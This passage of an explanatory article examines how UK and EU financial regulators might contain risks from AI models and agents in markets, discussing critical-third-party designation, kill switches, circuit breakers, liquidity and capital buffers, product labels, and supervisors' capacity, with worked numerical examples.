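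The Committee was harsher on the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, which had not yet used its power to designate critical third parties. These are suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Reuters reported in April 2026 that the Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was fairly pleased with the Bank but "perplexed" by the Treasury's inertia.

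The Treasury has since designated cloud providers as critical third parties. The first four, the relevant subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, came under the regime on 13 July 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

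The Treasury has met the Committee's demand for cloud providers but only partly for AI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on its list of critical third parties. All four cloud companies on the list also sell access to language models, but oversight covers only the resilience of the services they provide to financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. Regulators can require scenario tests, self-assessments and incident reports, among other duties, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. These should help if a model stops working, but may not help if it keeps running and consistently misreads accounts.

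The EU has a similar gap. It has designated 19 technology providers under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, but Cecchetti and colleagues point out that the Act is designed for resilience and does not cover systemic risks that the providers create.

### Stopping a whole market

Exchanges record every order and price, but a circuit breaker uses only the price, and it works whatever caused the move. In June 2026, Breeden asked whether markets with AI agents also need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. By the end of September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

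Stopping every model at once could make a crash worse, because models buy as well as sell. Suppose investors want to sell £100 million of a bond in the next hour and others are willing to buy £90 million, leaving a shortfall of £10 million. Models account for £60 million of the selling and £70 million of the buying. If the authorities switch off all the models, £40 million of selling remains but only £20 million of buying, so the shortfall doubles to £20 million.

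Suppose a single faulty model accounts for £50 million of the selling and none of the buying. If the authorities switch off only that model, there is more than enough buying to match the remaining £50 million of sales. But to do this they would need to know which model produced each order, so orders would have to carry a label that matches the register. They would also have to identify the faulty model within minutes, and might choose one that was selling for good reasons.

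Reducing limits would be less drastic. The supervisor could send a signal to firms' execution boundaries that cuts every agent's selling limit by 80%. The thirty funds could then sell £120 million of water bonds a day instead of £600 million, while market-makers' models kept buying. This would also work for bonds that dealers and investors trade directly with each other, where no exchange can pause the market.

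Cecchetti and colleagues expect that authorities will need circuit breakers that cover more markets and act more often, probably with the help of AI. They also warn that a breaker can speed up selling. If trading stops after a 7% fall, anyone who needs to sell has a reason to hurry once the price is down 6%, and research they cite finds that volatility rises sharply near the threshold. A strict breaker in one country might also push trading to another.

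### Cushions, labels and a share of the losses

Monitoring will not catch every mistake, so Cecchetti and colleagues also want the financial system to withstand those that get through. In autumn 2025 they judged that existing tools would probably be sufficient if authorities recalibrated them, but accepted that later advances could require an entirely new approach.

Liquidity rules are the clearest candidate. The bank with £50 billion of deposits held £5 billion in cash and easily sold assets, an amount its customers' agents could withdraw in an afternoon. If the authorities doubled the requirement and these assets earned one percentage point less than loans, the bank would give up £50 million a year. The larger buffer would give the bank more time, but the agents might still exhaust it by moving 20% of deposits the next day. The report therefore also suggests that central banks check whether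 they can lend fast enough and to enough kinds of institutions.

Supervisors could make a bank hold more capital if it uses or oversees AI carelessly. The extra capital would protect the bank's creditors from a bad lending model even if no one had found the error. It would do little about the thirty funds, because investment funds don't hold capital the way banks do.

The proposal to label financial products that use AI seems weaker. A label might help a saver choose between two funds, but it wouldn't make either fund's agent less likely to sell at the same time as the others. If nearly every fund carried the label, savers would learn very little from it. Labels could even spread a panic if news of a flaw in one model led savers to withdraw from every labelled fund.

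Under a "skin in the game" requirement, AI providers would bear some of the cost of failures. If thirty funds each lost £2.4 million because a model misread their accounts, and the provider had to cover a tenth, it would pay £7.2 million. This would give the provider a reason to test the model on new accounting rules. But the funds would have to show that the model, not their own instructions, caused the loss. Cecchetti and colleagues say that clear legal responsibility has to come first, and that EU financial authorities have no power over AI providers, most of which are based outside the EU. They also worry that insurers might sell protection against these losses and build up a dangerous concentration of risk.

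Firms that use AI would face a "level of sophistication" requirement, similar to the competence tests that bank managers already have to pass. A supervisor could apply this by requiring a fund to contain a simulated failure before it may use an agent to trade.

### Which measures stop which kind of harm?

| How harm spreads | What could help most | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Funds sell together and force borrowers to sell | Adding up limits across firms, and a shared stress scenario | Sales by funds outside the supervisor's reach |
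| Banks make the same lending mistake | Comparison with a different model, and more capital | An error that both models share |
| Depositors' agents withdraw money quickly | More liquid assets, and fast central bank lending | Withdrawals larger than the reserves |
| Market-makers switch off their models | A simpler program that can take over | Trading too fast or complex for that program |
| Trading programs learn to collude | Records of the gap between buying and selling prices | A gap that looks like a normal response to risk |

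Lending mistakes are the hardest to catch with controls designed for trading. Each loan is within its limit and no price falls, so no alarm goes off. A supervisor could ask all twenty banks to run the same 1,000 loan applications through their current model and an older one, then investigate the cases where the two models' results differ most. Late payments would be another early signal, but in a strong economy there may be few of them until it is too late.

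Customers' agents are also hard to monitor because no bank lists them in its register. Consortium members thought agents that actively drive customers' behaviour might need kill switches of their own, but it is not clear who would operate the switches. A bank that blocks its customers' agents during a rush of withdrawals may frighten the customers into withdrawing the money themselves.

### Do supervisors have the data and the staff?

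Cecchetti and colleagues warn that supervisors with conventional tools will be "blind to emerging risks". They describe an arms race in which authorities on tight budgets compete with hedge funds and technology companies for the same experts. A supervisor that can't test models itself may have to accept the industry's assurances, as supervisors often did with complex derivatives before 2008. Cecchetti and colleagues recommend that EU countries share the cost of the necessary staff and computers. Adrian adds that authorities could use specialised outside institutions to assess complex systems.

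High-frequency trading is a good counterexample, which Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge. Supervisors never matched the traders' technology, and this has had no apparent systemic consequences. They doubt that the same will be true of AI because firms will use it much more widely.

British authorities have begun overseeing critical third parties, and Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that they are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost.

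Running the tests need not be expensive. Suppose thirty funds each run their agents 20 times on 500 invented companies. At 50p a run, the 300,000 runs would cost £150,000. The funds could run the tests on their own systems and send the supervisor only the decisions, so the supervisor wouldn't need copies of their models. It would need the legal power to demand the results, a few people who can write good scenarios, and some way to catch a fund that sends in better answers than its agent gave. To check the answers, the supervisor could rerun a random 2% of the cases at the funds' offices for about £3,000.
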